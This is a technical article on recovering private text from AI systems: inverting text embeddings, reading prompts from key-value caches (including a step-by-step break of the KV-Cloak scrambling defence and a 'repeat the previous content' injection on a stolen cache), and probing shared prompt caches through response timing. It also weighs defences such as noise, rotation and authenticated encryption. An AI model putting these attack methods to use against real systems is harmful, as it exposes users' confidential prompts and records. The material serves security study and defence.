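In February 2026, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, combined ZSInvert's guided writing with ALGEN's conversion matrix. A small language model proposes up to 1,000 next tokens, and the attacker embeds the resulting candidates on their own machine. A matrix converts these embeddings into the victim's space, and the attacker sends only the most promising candidates to the victim's model, starting with 150 and then fewer and fewer. The replies improve the matrix for the next token. If *E* holds the attacker's embeddings of the texts sent so far and *Ẽ* the victim's, the update is

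*W* = (*E*ᵀ*E* + *λI*)⁻¹*E*ᵀ*Ẽ*

The term *λI* keeps the matrix stable when there are few texts to learn from. Inverting one embedding took about 2,180 queries and required no leaked pairs or prior training. Against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the reconstructions scored about 26 out of 100 on ROUGE-L for both web passages and medical abstracts. In one example from a different embedding model, the attack recovered the text's topic, BACnet, a communication protocol for building automation, but lost the mention of heating and ventilation.

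Another method from the same month uses masked diffusion. This kind of model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes, so it can revise the whole text at once and doesn't have to write left to right.

| Attack | Queries to the embedding model | Texts paired with embeddings | Training | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | Millions for training, then more for each text | About 5 million | Two models for each embedding model | Up to 92% of 32-token passages exactly |
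| TEIA | None | A small leaked set | A substitute for the embedding model | Fragments |
| ZSInvert | Many for each text | None | One correction model, reusable | About half the words, often the main point |
| ALGEN | None, if pairs have leaked | About 1,000 for best results | One generator, reusable, and a matrix | Some key information |
| vec2vec | None | None, but many unpaired embeddings | A translator between two spaces | An embedding that another attack can then invert |
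| Zero2Text | About 2,180 for each text | None beforehand | None | About a third of the words, some names and phrases |

The newer attacks are easier to carry out, but they recover less. Kim and colleagues report that Zero2Text scored 6.4 times as high as Vec2Text on matching pairs of words, but they had trained Vec2Text on 1,000 training pairs instead of 5 million. Their comparison is useful for judging an attacker with little data, though one with the budget for full training would still do better with Vec2Text on short texts.

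### Finding out which model made the embeddings

Most of these attacks require the attacker to know which embedding model to query. The length of the vectors narrows the choice, but several popular models produce vectors of the same length.

Raelijohn and colleagues showed that an outsider can sometimes identify the model from search results alone. The attacker needs a copy of the documents the system searches, so the method works for a search engine over public documents but not for the clinic's private notes. The attacker indexes the documents with each candidate model, sends the same query to the real system and to each copy, and compares the sets of documents returned. The attacker can usually rule out any candidate whose set differs from the real system's.

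The method distinguished all 13 models in the test. Meaningless strings of letters worked especially well as queries, and any one of the 11 was enough to distinguish all the models. Refusing to return documents with a cosine similarity below 0.5 stopped the strings from working, but for one model it also cut the share of relevant documents found from 54% to 15%.

### Commercial embeddings in 2026

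The models Vec2Text originally targeted are now several years old. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained it against two newer commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and against GTR-base for comparison. Training against the OpenAI model took about 61 hours on five graphics processors. They then tested the attack on five categories of text, with 800 samples of 60 to 80 characters in each. The table gives the percentage of samples recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces.

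| Type of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

Elaasar and Lopes took the health-related texts in the first row from a public collection of instructions to chatbots, by searching for words such as "doctor" and "symptom". The study included no clinical notes, so the first row is not a finding about medical records. Many health-related requests to chatbots follow a pattern, like asking for the symptoms of a disease, and a model that has learned the pattern has less of the text left to predict. With 800 samples, chance in the choice of texts accounts for only about 3.5 percentage points either way, so the gap between the first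 two rows is real for these collections, but its cause is unclear.

The study used one attack and trained it once for each model, so another training run could change the figures. It also had no control that ran the attack without the right embedding, which would have shown how much the language model could guess by itself. Elaasar and Lopes did not count how often the attack recovered names, numbers or diagnoses, which matter more to a patient than the exact wording.

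Other features of the study probably make its figures an underestimate of what a determined thief could do. The attack made at most five corrections and kept one candidate at a time. In the original experiments with GTR-base, adding beam search, which keeps several candidates, to 50 corrections raised exact recovery from 41% to 92%. Elaasar and Lopes do not present their figures as an upper limit.

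The patient's note is at least 15 times as long as these samples. If the clinic embedded it whole, a thief would be unlikely to recover it word for word with any of these attacks. But search systems often split documents into pieces and embed each one. If the clinic stored an embedding for every sentence, the thief would have a dozen or so short targets, including the sentence with the drug and the dose.

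### Repeating the original experiments

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated Vec2Text's main experiments with the trained models its developers had released. They recovered 94% of 32-token passages exactly from GTR-base embeddings, slightly more than in the original experiments. For passages of about 81 tokens embedded with OpenAI's older model, they matched the original 8%.

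Each attack model worked best on texts as long as those it was trained on. The released attack on OpenAI's older embedding model, trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, recovered only 4.8% of 32-token passages, compared with 60.9% in the original paper. Morris and colleagues got the higher figure with a separate model for short passages, which they never released. A thief who doesn't know how long the original texts were may need several attack models, or one trained on mixed lengths.

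Results on unfamiliar kinds of text were also often lower than in the original paper. On tweets related to news articles, for instance, the BLEU score, which measures matching words and phrases on a scale of 0 to 100, was 58 instead of 81. Seputis and colleagues suspect that the original experiments used other versions of the trained models and very small samples, sometimes only 90 texts.

They then tried passwords, which have little meaning for an embedding to preserve. From a real leak, they took 1,000 easy passwords (like "mafia4"), 1,000 medium ones and 1,000 hard ones. The attack on OpenAI's older model recovered 36% of the easy ones exactly, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The attack on GTR-base recovered none, for reasons that remain unclear. Neither attack had trained on passwords. For common passwords, an attacker would probably do better with a candidate test on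 a list of known ones.

### Noise and rounding as defences

Morris and colleagues proposed a simple defence, which is to add a little random noise to every number in an embedding before storing it:

*φ*<sub>noisy</sub>(*x*) = *φ*(*x*) + *λε*

Here *ε* is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution and *λ* sets the strength of the noise. At *λ* = 0.01, search quality hardly changed, falling from 0.302 to 0.296 on a standard scale, while Vec2Text's BLEU score fell from 80 to 10. At *λ* = 0.1, search stopped working, because the noise adds up over all the numbers in a vector. For a vector of 768 numbers and length one, noise of 0.01 has a total length of about 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28, so the vector still points in nearly the same direction. Noise of 0.1 has a length of about 2.8, so the resulting vector points mostly in the direction of the noise.

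Seputis and colleagues found the same pattern on five collections of text. They also tested 8-bit quantisation, which rounds each number in the embedding to one of 256 levels. Search quality barely changed on any of the five collections, while BLEU scores fell from 36–63 to 16–27. Quantisation needs no tuning, whereas a poor choice of *λ* either leaves the text exposed or ruins the search.

In all of these tests, the attack models were trained on clean embeddings and then applied to altered ones, without accounting for the defence. An attacker who knew about the noise could easily add the same noise to the training pairs. If the clinic recomputed its index several times with fresh noise, a thief with several backups could average the versions, and averaging four would halve the noise. Both papers acknowledge that an attacker might adapt, but neither includes a test against one who did.

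Zhang and colleagues found that noise fails even against an attacker who doesn't adapt to it. With GTR-base, ZSInvert's word overlap was 54 both without noise and at *λ* = 0.01. The attack ranks its guesses by their distance from the stolen embedding, much as a search ranks documents by their distance from a query, so noise too weak to disrupt search does little to disrupt the attack. At *λ* = 0.1, the overlap fell to 32, but that much noise also made the embeddings useless to their owner. Noise may still have some value because Vec2Text can no longer recover near-exact text without retraining, but ZSInvert can still recover the rough meaning.

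Kim and colleagues tested noise designed to satisfy local differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how well anyone can tell similar inputs apart. Weak noise barely affected Zero2Text. The strongest setting cut its ROUGE-L score on medical abstracts from about 26 to 14, and replacing the calibrated noise with plain random noise gave a score of about 10. They didn't measure search quality at these settings, so the experiment doesn't show whether a database could use the stronger ones. *ALGEN* reports that none of the existing defences in its tests protected the embeddings adequately while keeping them useful.

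This work includes no comparable test of quantisation, and there is reason to doubt that quantisation protects text. If a vector has length one and its largest entry is 0.15, the 8-bit levels are about 0.15 / 127 ≈ 0.0012 apart, and the typical rounding error is about 0.0003. Vec2Text still worked fairly well with noise of 0.001, about three times as large. The steep fall that Seputis and colleagues measured may therefore come from how they rounded the vectors or from a weakness in that one trained model. Until someone retrains the attack on rounded embeddings, an organisation shouldn't rely on rounding to protect its text.

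### Encryption that preserves distances

With ordinary encryption, a database has to decrypt the embeddings before it can compare them. Some designs instead use a secret key to transform the embeddings while preserving the distances between them, so the server can search without seeing the originals.

The simplest version multiplies every vector by the same secret number. Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so this leaves search results unchanged, but it also preserves everything an attacker needs. For example, multiplying (3, 4) by 7 gives (21, 28), and both vectors become (0.6, 0.8) when rescaled to length one. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) concludes that such scaling has no effect in practice.

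A secret rotation is stronger. The owner chooses a rotation matrix *Q*, stores *Qa* in place of each embedding *a*, and rotates each query in the same way. Because *Q*ᵀ*Q* is the identity matrix, every comparison gives the same result as before:

(*Qa*) · (*Qb*) = *a*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*Qb* = *a* · *b*

A thief without *Q* can no longer test a guess by embedding it and comparing it with a stolen vector, because the two point in unrelated directions. This stops Vec2Text and ZSInvert in the forms described above. But the thief still has every distance between the stored records, so they can group the notes by subject, spot near-duplicates and find the patients whose messages resemble one the thief already knows about.

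The rotation also fails once the thief can match enough stored vectors to known texts. Each match gives the thief an ordinary embedding and its rotated version. For vectors of 1,536 numbers, 1,536 independent pairs determine *Q*, and the thief can then undo the rotation for every record in the database.

An attacker using ALGEN doesn't need to work out *Q*. Rotating the victim's embeddings turns the table *V* into *VQ*ᵀ. If *W* was the best conversion matrix before the rotation, *QW* does equally well after it, because *VQ*ᵀ*QW* = *VW*. The same number of pairs should therefore give the same accuracy as without the rotation. However, the attacker can no longer get those pairs by querying the public embedding model and needs texts that are in the database itself. A former employee may have copies of old letters, and patients know what they wrote in their own messages.

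Some designs add noise to the rotated or rescaled vectors so that distances are only approximately preserved. Stronger noise hides the distances better but makes the search less accurate, as it does for unencrypted embeddings.

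## Reading prompts from a key-value cache

A key-value cache gives an attacker much more information than an embedding does, because it stores separate entries for every token at every layer. An attacker can therefore recover a prompt one token at a time, much as SipIt does with hidden states. The attacks in this section work only if the attacker can read the stored numbers. An outsider who can only measure a service's response times has to use other methods and usually learns less.

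### Who can read the cache

In an ordinary service, the provider already receives the patient's note as text, so it learns nothing new from the cache. The risk is greater when the cache reaches people who were never meant to see the text, such as the administrator of a storage system, the company that hosts it, or a thief with one of its disks. Moving caches off the graphics processor gives more such people access. In usage data that operators shared for *LMCache* (2025), a paper on software for storing and reusing caches, the portion of caches too large for the processor's memory grew over five weeks.

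In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) consider the case of an operator who runs the machines but is not supposed to see the prompts. Some cloud services use confidential hardware, which shields a running program even from the computer's owner. If the shielded memory is too small for the caches, the service moves them outside it, where the operator can read them. Luo and colleagues say services almost always store caches unencrypted, but they give no figures, and OpenAI says it may encrypt the ones it stores.

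The attacker in this study also has the model's weights, which SipIt requires too.

### Solving for the input

The simplest attack reverses the calculation that produced the cache. In the first layer, a token's value vector is

*v* = *W*<sub>V</sub>*x*

where *x* is the token's embedding after a standard rescaling. If *W*<sub>V</sub> is a square, invertible table, the attacker can compute *x* = *W*<sub>V</sub>⁻¹*v* and look up which token has that embedding. Keys work the same way, except that the attacker first has to undo a rotation that records the token's position. The rotation is part of the model's public design.

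This works on older models such as LLaMA-7B, Meta's model from 2023, in which every attention head has its own keys and values, so *W*<sub>V</sub> has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. In Llama 3.1 8B, several query heads share each set of keys and values, a design called grouped-query attention. All the value vectors for a token together contain only 1,024 numbers, computed from the 4,096 numbers in *x*. The attacker therefore has 1,024 equations for 4,096 unknowns, and infinitely many inputs satisfy them. Adding the keys gives at most 2,048 equations, which is still too few.

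Luo and colleagues found one exception among models with grouped-query attention. An approximate solution recovered Llama 3.2 1B's prompts almost perfectly from the first layer. They attribute this to the high rank of the model's table relative to the size of its hidden states. That explanation seems incomplete, because the model computes 512 values from 2,048 numbers, the same ratio as in Llama 3.1 8B, where the attack failed.

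Grouped-query attention stops the attacker from solving for *x*, but the attacker can still identify the token. In the first layer, *x* can only be one of 128,000 vectors, one for each token in the model's vocabulary. The attacker can compute the value vector for each token in advance and look for the stored vector among them.

In deeper layers, *x* also depends on the earlier tokens. Reversing the calculation there gives a hidden state that doesn't correspond to any single token, and the attack recovered essentially nothing from the middle and last layers of any model.

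### Matching candidate tokens

The collision attack works at any layer because it only runs the model forward. At each position *i*, the attacker tries candidate tokens *t* and chooses the one whose key or value is closest to the stolen entry:

*t̂*<sub>*i*</sub> = argmin<sub>*t*</sub> ‖*K*<sub>stolen</sub>(*i*) − *K*<sub>local</sub>(*i*; *t*)‖

Luo and colleagues made the search faster by testing tokens in batches of 256, starting with those the model assigned the highest probability. They accepted a candidate if its distance was more than three standard deviations below the batch average. With Llama 3.2 1B, this took 5.06 seconds per prompt for each layer. Testing only the most likely eighth of the vocabulary cut the time to 2.17 seconds and kept 96.1% of the quality.

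Stopping early causes mistakes. A wrong token passes the three-deviation test about 0.13% of the time. If the right token is 64th in the queue, the attacker has to reject 63 wrong ones first, which has a probability of about 0.9987⁶³, or 92%. The chance of getting 20 such tokens right in a row is about 18%. A mistake also disrupts what follows, because every later entry depends on the tokens before it.

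An attacker who can submit prompts and read the resulting caches can do much better. They measure how far correct and incorrect tokens typically are from the stored entry, then set the cutoff between those two distances. With this calibration, the attack recovered prompts almost perfectly from every layer tested in the five models where the attacker had the exact weights.

### Making the model repeat its context

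An attacker can also load a stolen cache into their own copy of the model and append an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content." The model processes the instruction with the stolen keys and values as its context, and often outputs text close to the original prompt.

This injection attack takes a single run of the model, but it is less accurate than the collision attack and needs the cache from all layers rather than just one. Luo and colleagues expect it to work even when a server has discarded part of the cache to save space, since the remainder may still carry the prompt's meaning.

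They tested all three attacks on 1,000 samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The table gives BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and unrelated text scored below about 0.1 in these tests. Cells with three numbers show scores for the first, middle and last layers.

| Model | Inversion, first layer | Collision | Collision with calibration | Injection |
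|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.00 | 0.45 / 0.77 / 0.61 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.79 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.06 | 0.78 / 0.67 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.87 / 0.65 / 0.76 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.23 | 0.92 / 0.55 / 0.78 | 1.00 / 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, attacked with the original model's weights | 0.08 | 0.64 / 0.49 / 0.64 | 0.89 / 0.26 / 0.76 | 0.61 |
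| LLaMA-2-7B, attacked with LLaMA-7B's weights | 0.07 | 0.06 / 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.08 / 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.09 |

The last two rows show how closely the attacker's model has to match the one that produced the cache. A company that fine-tunes a public model and keeps the new weights secret gets only partial protection, because fine-tuning leaves most of the weights nearly unchanged. The attack fails completely if the attacker uses the weights of a separately trained model, even one from the same family.

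Adding noise to the cache protects it poorly. Luo and colleagues tried noise calibrated for differential privacy, which Kim and colleagues tested on embeddings. The parameter *ε* limits how much the protected data may reveal, and values around 1 count as strong protection. At *ε* = 1 or 10, Llama 3.2 1B could no longer answer questions. At *ε* = 100 million, which guarantees practically no privacy, the model's score on a reading test still fell from 0.457 to 0.258, while the calibrated collision attack scored at least 0.97.

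### KV-Cloak

Luo and colleagues proposed a defence called KV-Cloak, which scrambles the cache with operations that the server can reverse. Serving software such as vLLM, a widely used open-source program, stores the cache in blocks of, typically, 16 tokens. For one attention head, a block of values is a table *V* with *b* rows, one for each token, and *d* columns. KV-Cloak stores

*C* = *SP*(*VM* + *A*)

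- *M* is a secret rotation of the columns, which developers can build into the model's weights in advance.
- *A* is a marker, a row of large numbers that the system adds to one row of the block.
- *P* shuffles the rows at random, with a fresh shuffle for every block.
- *S* is a secret rotation that mixes the rows together.

The server undoes *S*, finds the marker by its size and subtracts it. It can leave the rows shuffled, because the order in which attention adds up the tokens' contributions doesn't affect the result, and each key already encodes its token's position.

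Luo and colleagues knew that *S* and *M* would not be enough alone. An attacker who submits chosen prompts can subtract one scrambled block from another and solve for both tables. The shuffle was supposed to prevent this, since the attacker would not know which row was which. There are *b*! ways to shuffle *b* rows, or about 21 trillion for 16 rows, and Luo and colleagues put the work of finding the secrets at about

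(*b*²*d* + *bd*²) × *b*!

operations. They considered this infeasible. For 16 rows and 128 columns the formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁸, which is less than it seems. Constant factors aside, one graphics processor doing 10 trillion operations per second would finish in about a week. With 32 rows, the search really would be hopeless.

In their tests, KV-Cloak reduced the scores of all three attacks to the level of unrelated text and hardly changed the models' accuracy. It took 15.4 milliseconds per gigabyte of cache, while their implementation of AES, the standard encryption method, took 3,021. However, all three attacks had been designed for unprotected caches, and none included a step for working out the secrets.

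### How repeated tokens defeat the shuffle

Yi, Cheng and colleagues showed in *When Shuffling Fails* (November 2026) that an attacker can recover those secrets without searching through the shufflings. The attacker submits a prompt that repeats a single token many times. In the first layer, identical tokens have identical value vectors, so every row of a block is the same. Shuffling these rows changes only the position of the marker, so the *b*! possible shufflings produce only *b* different blocks.

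A block might have four rows and two columns, with every row equal to (1, 2) after the secret rotation *M*. The marker adds (6, 8) to one row, making it (7, 10). There are 4! = 24 ways to shuffle the rows, but they give only four different results, one for each position of (7, 10), and six shuffles lead to each. If all four rows were different, the 24 shuffles would give 24 different results.

Next, *S* mixes the rows. Suppose it replaces rows *r*₁ to *r*₄ with these combinations:

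- ½(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + *r*₄)
- ½(*r*₁ − *r*₂ + *r*₃ − *r*₄)
- ½(*r*₁ + *r*₂ − *r*₃ − *r*₄)
- ½(*r*₁ − *r*₂ − *r*₃ + *r*₄)

The attacker doesn't know these combinations and sees only the stored blocks. There are four kinds of block, one for each position of the marker.

| Stored row | Marker in row 1 | Marker in row 2 | Marker in row 3 | Marker in row 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 8) | (5, 8) | (5, 8) | (5, 8) |
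| 2 | (3, 4) | (−3, −4) | (3, 4) | (−3, −4) |
| 3 | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (−3, −4) | (−3, −4) |
| 4 | (3, 4) | (−3, −4) | (−3, −4) | (3, 4) |

The attacker can now work out each secret in turn:

1. **The marker.** Subtracting one block from another removes the repeated token, which is the same in both. The first column minus the second leaves (0, 0), (6, 8), (0, 0) and (6, 8), so the marker points in the direction of (6, 8). The total length of the difference is always √2 times the marker's length. Here it is √200 ≈ 14.1, so the marker's length is 10 and the marker is (6, 8).
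2. **The row totals of *S*.** The attacker removes everything that points in the marker's direction. What is left comes from the repeated token and is zero in every row but the first. The row totals always have a combined length of √*b*, which is 2 here, so they must be (2, 0, 0, 0) or (−2, 0, 0, 0).
3. **The rotated token.** The attacker multiplies each stored row by its total, adds up the results, subtracts the marker and divides by *b*. With the positive total, this gives (2 × (5, 8) − (6, 8)) / 4 = (1, 2). The negative total gives (−4, −6), which is too long. The attacker knows the right length because a rotation doesn't change it and the public model supplies the token's ordinary value vector.
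4. **The columns of *S*.** Taking the repeated token out of the first block leaves (3, 4), half the marker, in every row. The first column of *S* is therefore (½, ½, ½, ½), and the other three blocks give the other columns.
5. **The rotation *M*.** If the token's ordinary value vector is (2, −1), a quarter turn takes it to (1, 2). In a real block, KV-Cloak rotates the columns in pairs, and the attacker finds the angle for each pair in this way.

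KV-Cloak's developers added the marker partly because shuffling has no effect on repeated tokens. But the marker is the only thing that differs between the blocks, so it reveals the secrets.

The attacker has to see the marker in all 16 positions, which takes about 54 blocks on average for one attention head. In 100 trials with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small public model, calibration never succeeded with a prompt of 512 repeated tokens, succeeded 60 times with 1,024 tokens, and always succeeded with 2,048. Submitting the prompt and computing the secrets took under a second for this model and under two seconds for Llama 3.2 1B.

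The attacker can then read other people's blocks. For each one, they try all 16 positions for the marker, undo *S* and *M*, and compare the rows with the value vectors for every token in the vocabulary. The position that gives the closest matches is the right one. This took 43 seconds per 1,000 tokens for the Qwen model and 120 for Llama 3.2 1B, so reading the patient's note would take between 13 and 36 seconds.

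Yi and colleagues tested the attack on 3,000 English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. They used eleven models with up to 32 billion weights, in thirteen configurations. The attack recovered every token in every complete block, and also every token from caches that vLLM produced while running. Building *M* into the model's weights didn't prevent this, and neither did an optional feature of KV-Cloak that rescales the rows.

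### From unordered tokens to readable text

The attack recovers the tokens in each block but not their order, because the shuffle discards it. The attacker does know the order of the blocks. For the patient's note, the attacker would get about 19 short lists, each with the tokens of roughly a dozen words. If a list contained "tell", "husband", "please" and "not", the attacker could work out what the patient was asking with little further work.

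Yi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-0.5B to put each block's tokens in the most probable order, given the text reconstructed so far. They tried this on 602 of the prompts and used a sentence embedding model to measure how similar each result was to the original.

| Ordering method | Tokens in the right position | Prompts exactly right | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with earlier text | 28.6% | 1 of 602 | 0.947 |
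| Language model, each block alone | 11.7% | 0 of 602 | 0.927 |
| Random order within each block | 7.7% | 0 of 602 | 0.817 |

The similarity of 0.947 overstates how well the attack reconstructed the prompts, because the same tokens in random order already scored 0.817 and fewer than a third of the tokens ended up in the right place. The attack reveals almost everything about a prompt's vocabulary and subject but often leaves it unclear who did what to whom. The ordering model was very small, and a larger one might do better.

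An attacker who recovers a prompt's tokens but not their order can still identify some secrets. Yi and colleagues wrote 100 artificial requests, such as one asking to update a password, each containing a password, card number, Social Security number, medical record number, name or address. The attacker knew the rest of the request and had a list of 100 possible values for the secret. Comparing the recovered tokens with each value identified the right one in 95 cases. In the other five, two values consisted of the same tokens in a different order, so choosing between them at random gives an expected accuracy of 97.5% across all 100 requests. Without the recovered tokens, the attacker would have a 1% chance of guessing correctly.

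### What the attack requires

The attacker must be able to submit prompts of their choice and read the protected cache blocks for both their own prompts and the victim's. An operator with access to a shared storage pool could read the blocks there and submit prompts through an ordinary account with the service.

The attack also works only if KV-Cloak scrambled the attacker's and the victim's blocks with the same secrets. KV-Cloak's published code creates *S*, *M* and the marker once and reuses them for every later block. When Yi and colleagues replaced these secrets but kept the attacker's old calibration, recovery fell from 100% to 0.412%, and a new calibration brought it back to 100%. Separate secrets for each customer would therefore stop an outsider's calibration from working on the clinic's caches. Yi and colleagues did not measure how often real services share secrets between customers.

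The attack uses value vectors from the first layer, where each vector depends only on its own token. It doesn't work on deeper layers or on models that add position information before the first layer. Neither limit protects a service that uses KV-Cloak with Llama or Qwen, because an attacker with the whole cache has the first layer, and these models don't add position information before it.

Yi and colleagues warn that a modified design, such as one that replaces the secrets for every request, isn't secure just because one attack fails against it. Their tests also cast doubt on how accurately KV-Cloak restores a cache. They checked whether a model using KV-Cloak predicted the same next token, with nearly the same scores, as it would without protection. At 16-bit precision, KV-Cloak passed 172 of 18,060 checks with the original secrets and about as few with new ones. At 32-bit precision, it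 passed about two-thirds, and almost all the failures involved blocks that mixed text with padding. Luo and colleagues had measured standard benchmark accuracy, which can stay the same even if the model's scores shift.

Other defences have relied on the same kind of counting. *PermLLM* (2024) describes a system that splits a model's computation between parties and shuffles the intermediate results. Its developers acknowledge that the system is not provably secure, but they calculate that there are more than 2¹¹⁷ possible shufflings. Yi and colleagues found that repeated tokens leave only *b* distinguishable arrangements of the rows in PermLLM and in a 2025 scheme by Thomas and colleagues. They did not recover prompts from either system, so this result undermines the argument for their security but does not show that they leak text.

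Yi and colleagues reported the weakness to KV-Cloak's developers on 3 November 2026, and the developers confirmed it two weeks later.

### Encrypting the cache

As a replacement, Yi and colleagues built VeilKV, which encrypts the stored bytes with AES and attaches a tag that reveals any later change. The security of this method, called authenticated encryption, doesn't depend on what text an attacker submits. A repeated token produces no visible pattern because the method combines each stretch of data with a different stream of random-looking bits.

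VeilKV splits a prompt into a public beginning and a private remainder. In the clinic's case, the standard instructions would be public, and the server could store them once for all patients. VeilKV ties the patient's note to its owner, to one request and to the current version of the key. A trusted component checks all three before decrypting anything. It rejected every attempt in 493,640 tests that used altered data or the wrong owner, request or model. The restored caches matched the originals byte for byte.

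The added time is substantial. Yi and colleagues compared VeilKV with the slower form of KV-Cloak, which doesn't build *M* into the weights, on Llama 3.1 8B at 32-bit precision. The table gives median times.

| Operation | VeilKV, 32–63 tokens | VeilKV, 512–767 tokens | KV-Cloak, any of these lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the cache | 103 ms | 555 ms | 32–33 ms |
| Recovering the cache | 37 ms | 494 ms | 50–52 ms |

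These figures are consistent with the earlier claim that encryption is slow. At 32-bit precision, a prompt of 640 tokens has a cache of about 168 megabytes, so VeilKV takes roughly 3.3 seconds per gigabyte to protect the cache and 2.9 to recover it. Luo and colleagues measured 3.0 seconds for AES and called that prohibitive. By their figures, encrypting a cache took 88% as long as computing it, which would remove most of the benefit of keeping it.

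How much this matters depends on the length of the prompt. At the usual 16-bit precision, the cache for the patient's note takes up 39 megabytes. Judging from VeilKV's times for short and long prompts, encrypting it would take about a fifth of a second and decrypting it about a tenth. The server could do the encryption after sending the reply. The cache for a patient's file of 20,000 tokens would take nearly eight seconds to decrypt, too long to wait in a conversation.

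Both measurements probably overstate how much encryption has to slow a system down. VeilKV encrypts on the ordinary processor and moves the data back and forth, while Luo and colleagues used a basic implementation that did one step at a time. *PipeLLM* (2024) had already reduced a similar slowdown by encrypting data before the system needed it. When a server moved caches for OPT-30B, an older open model, in and out of the graphics processor, encryption lowered performance by 33% to 53%. Encrypting the data in advance cut the loss to between 5% and 14%.

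Graphics processors can also do the encryption themselves. *A High-Throughput AES-GCM Implementation on GPUs* (2026), which concerns astronomical catalogues, cites a speed of 878 gigabits per second for AES without authentication, or about 9 milliseconds per gigabyte. In the paper's own tests, authentication made encryption 1.7 to 4.9 times slower. Combining these figures gives an estimate of 16 to 45 milliseconds per gigabyte for authenticated encryption, the low end of which is close to KV-Cloak's 15. The figures come from different machines and leave out the time to move data, so the estimate is only a rough guide to what a faster VeilKV might achieve.

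Developers still disagree about whether the overhead of encrypting caches is acceptable. *Here is a GIFT* (2026), which describes a system for separating users' data on a shared server, calls this overhead significant. The system keeps caches in protected memory instead.

Luo and colleagues group standard encryption with homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, and reject both as too slow. But the two differ greatly in overhead. Standard encryption leaves the cache nearly the same size, whereas in *Cachemir* (2026), a homomorphically encrypted cache for Llama 3 8B takes up about 17 gigabytes for 1,024 tokens, more than 120 times its unencrypted size.

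Like standard encryption, VeilKV protects caches only in storage and in transit. Someone who can read the server's memory while the model is running can still use the collision attack, unless confidential hardware protects that memory. VeilKV's prototype only simulates the hardware that would protect its keys.

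## Leaks through cache timing, billing and model output

Some attackers never see a stored copy but can observe how it affects a system's behaviour. An older example from web security is CRIME, an attack that Juliano Rizzo and Thai Duong demonstrated in 2012 on browsers that compressed requests before encrypting them. Encryption hides a request's content but not its length. Compression makes the length depend on the content, because it replaces repeated text with a short reference to the first occurrence.

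Suppose a browser adds the secret "session=7f3a" to every request it sends to a bank. A malicious web page can make the browser send the bank requests that also contain a guess, such as "session=4", while the attacker measures the size of the encrypted traffic. The guess "session=7" matches one more character of the secret, so the request usually compresses to a slightly smaller size. The attacker keeps the 7 and moves on to the next character. For a secret of 32 characters with 16 possible values each, this takes at most 16 × 32 = 512 guesses, compared with up to 16³² for guessing the whole secret at once.

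A year later, Angelo Prado, Neal Harris and Yoel Gluck presented BREACH, which applied the same idea to compressed web pages that contain both a secret and text from the attacker. Browser makers stopped CRIME by turning off the compression of encrypted requests, but BREACH was harder to eliminate because websites rely on compression to load quickly.

A key-value cache that several users share creates a similar problem. One user's private text and another user's guesses go through the same cache, and the second user can measure the effect when a guess matches the text.

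### Testing guesses against a shared cache

To find reusable entries, a server splits each prompt into blocks of *B* tokens and computes a hash for each block. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) gives the usual rule:

*h*₀ = *H*(first block)

*h*<sub>*j*</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>*j*−1</sub>, block *j*)

Each hash includes the one before it, so a block matches only if all the earlier text matches too. Matching doesn't depend on who sent the request, so if two users' prompts begin with the same text, the server reuses the first user's blocks for the second.

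The second user can notice this because the reply starts sooner, and the service may also report how many input tokens came from the cache. *Mirage* (2026) writes a probe as *P*‖*c*‖*R*, where *P* is a beginning the attacker already knows, *c* is a guess at what comes next, and *R* is an optional ending. A fast reply suggests that someone recently sent *P* followed by *c*.

Response times are noisy, which can hide the difference between cached and uncached requests. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) measured when that difference is large enough to exploit. It grew with the length of the shared text and the size of the model. It shrank on faster processors and almost disappeared on busy servers, where requests spent more time in the queue than the cache could save. Token counts don't have this noise because server load doesn't affect them.

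### The 2025 audit of commercial services

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account, acting as the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and the researchers timed the reply. They compared 250 of these times with 250 for entirely new prompts, and counted a difference as real only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. Each test cost at most $8.44 on the chat services.

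Tests detected caching at eight providers. Seven of these shared a cache between unrelated customers for at least one model: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the model was text-embedding-3-small, an embedding model. The OpenAI and Anthropic chat models shared caches only within an organisation, as the companies' documentation said.

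DeepSeek's cache had no detectable effect on response times, although the token counts in its replies confirmed that the cache was working and that DeepSeek kept users' caches separate. An audit based only on timing can therefore miss a cache, and some of the nine providers where Gu and colleagues detected none may have had one.

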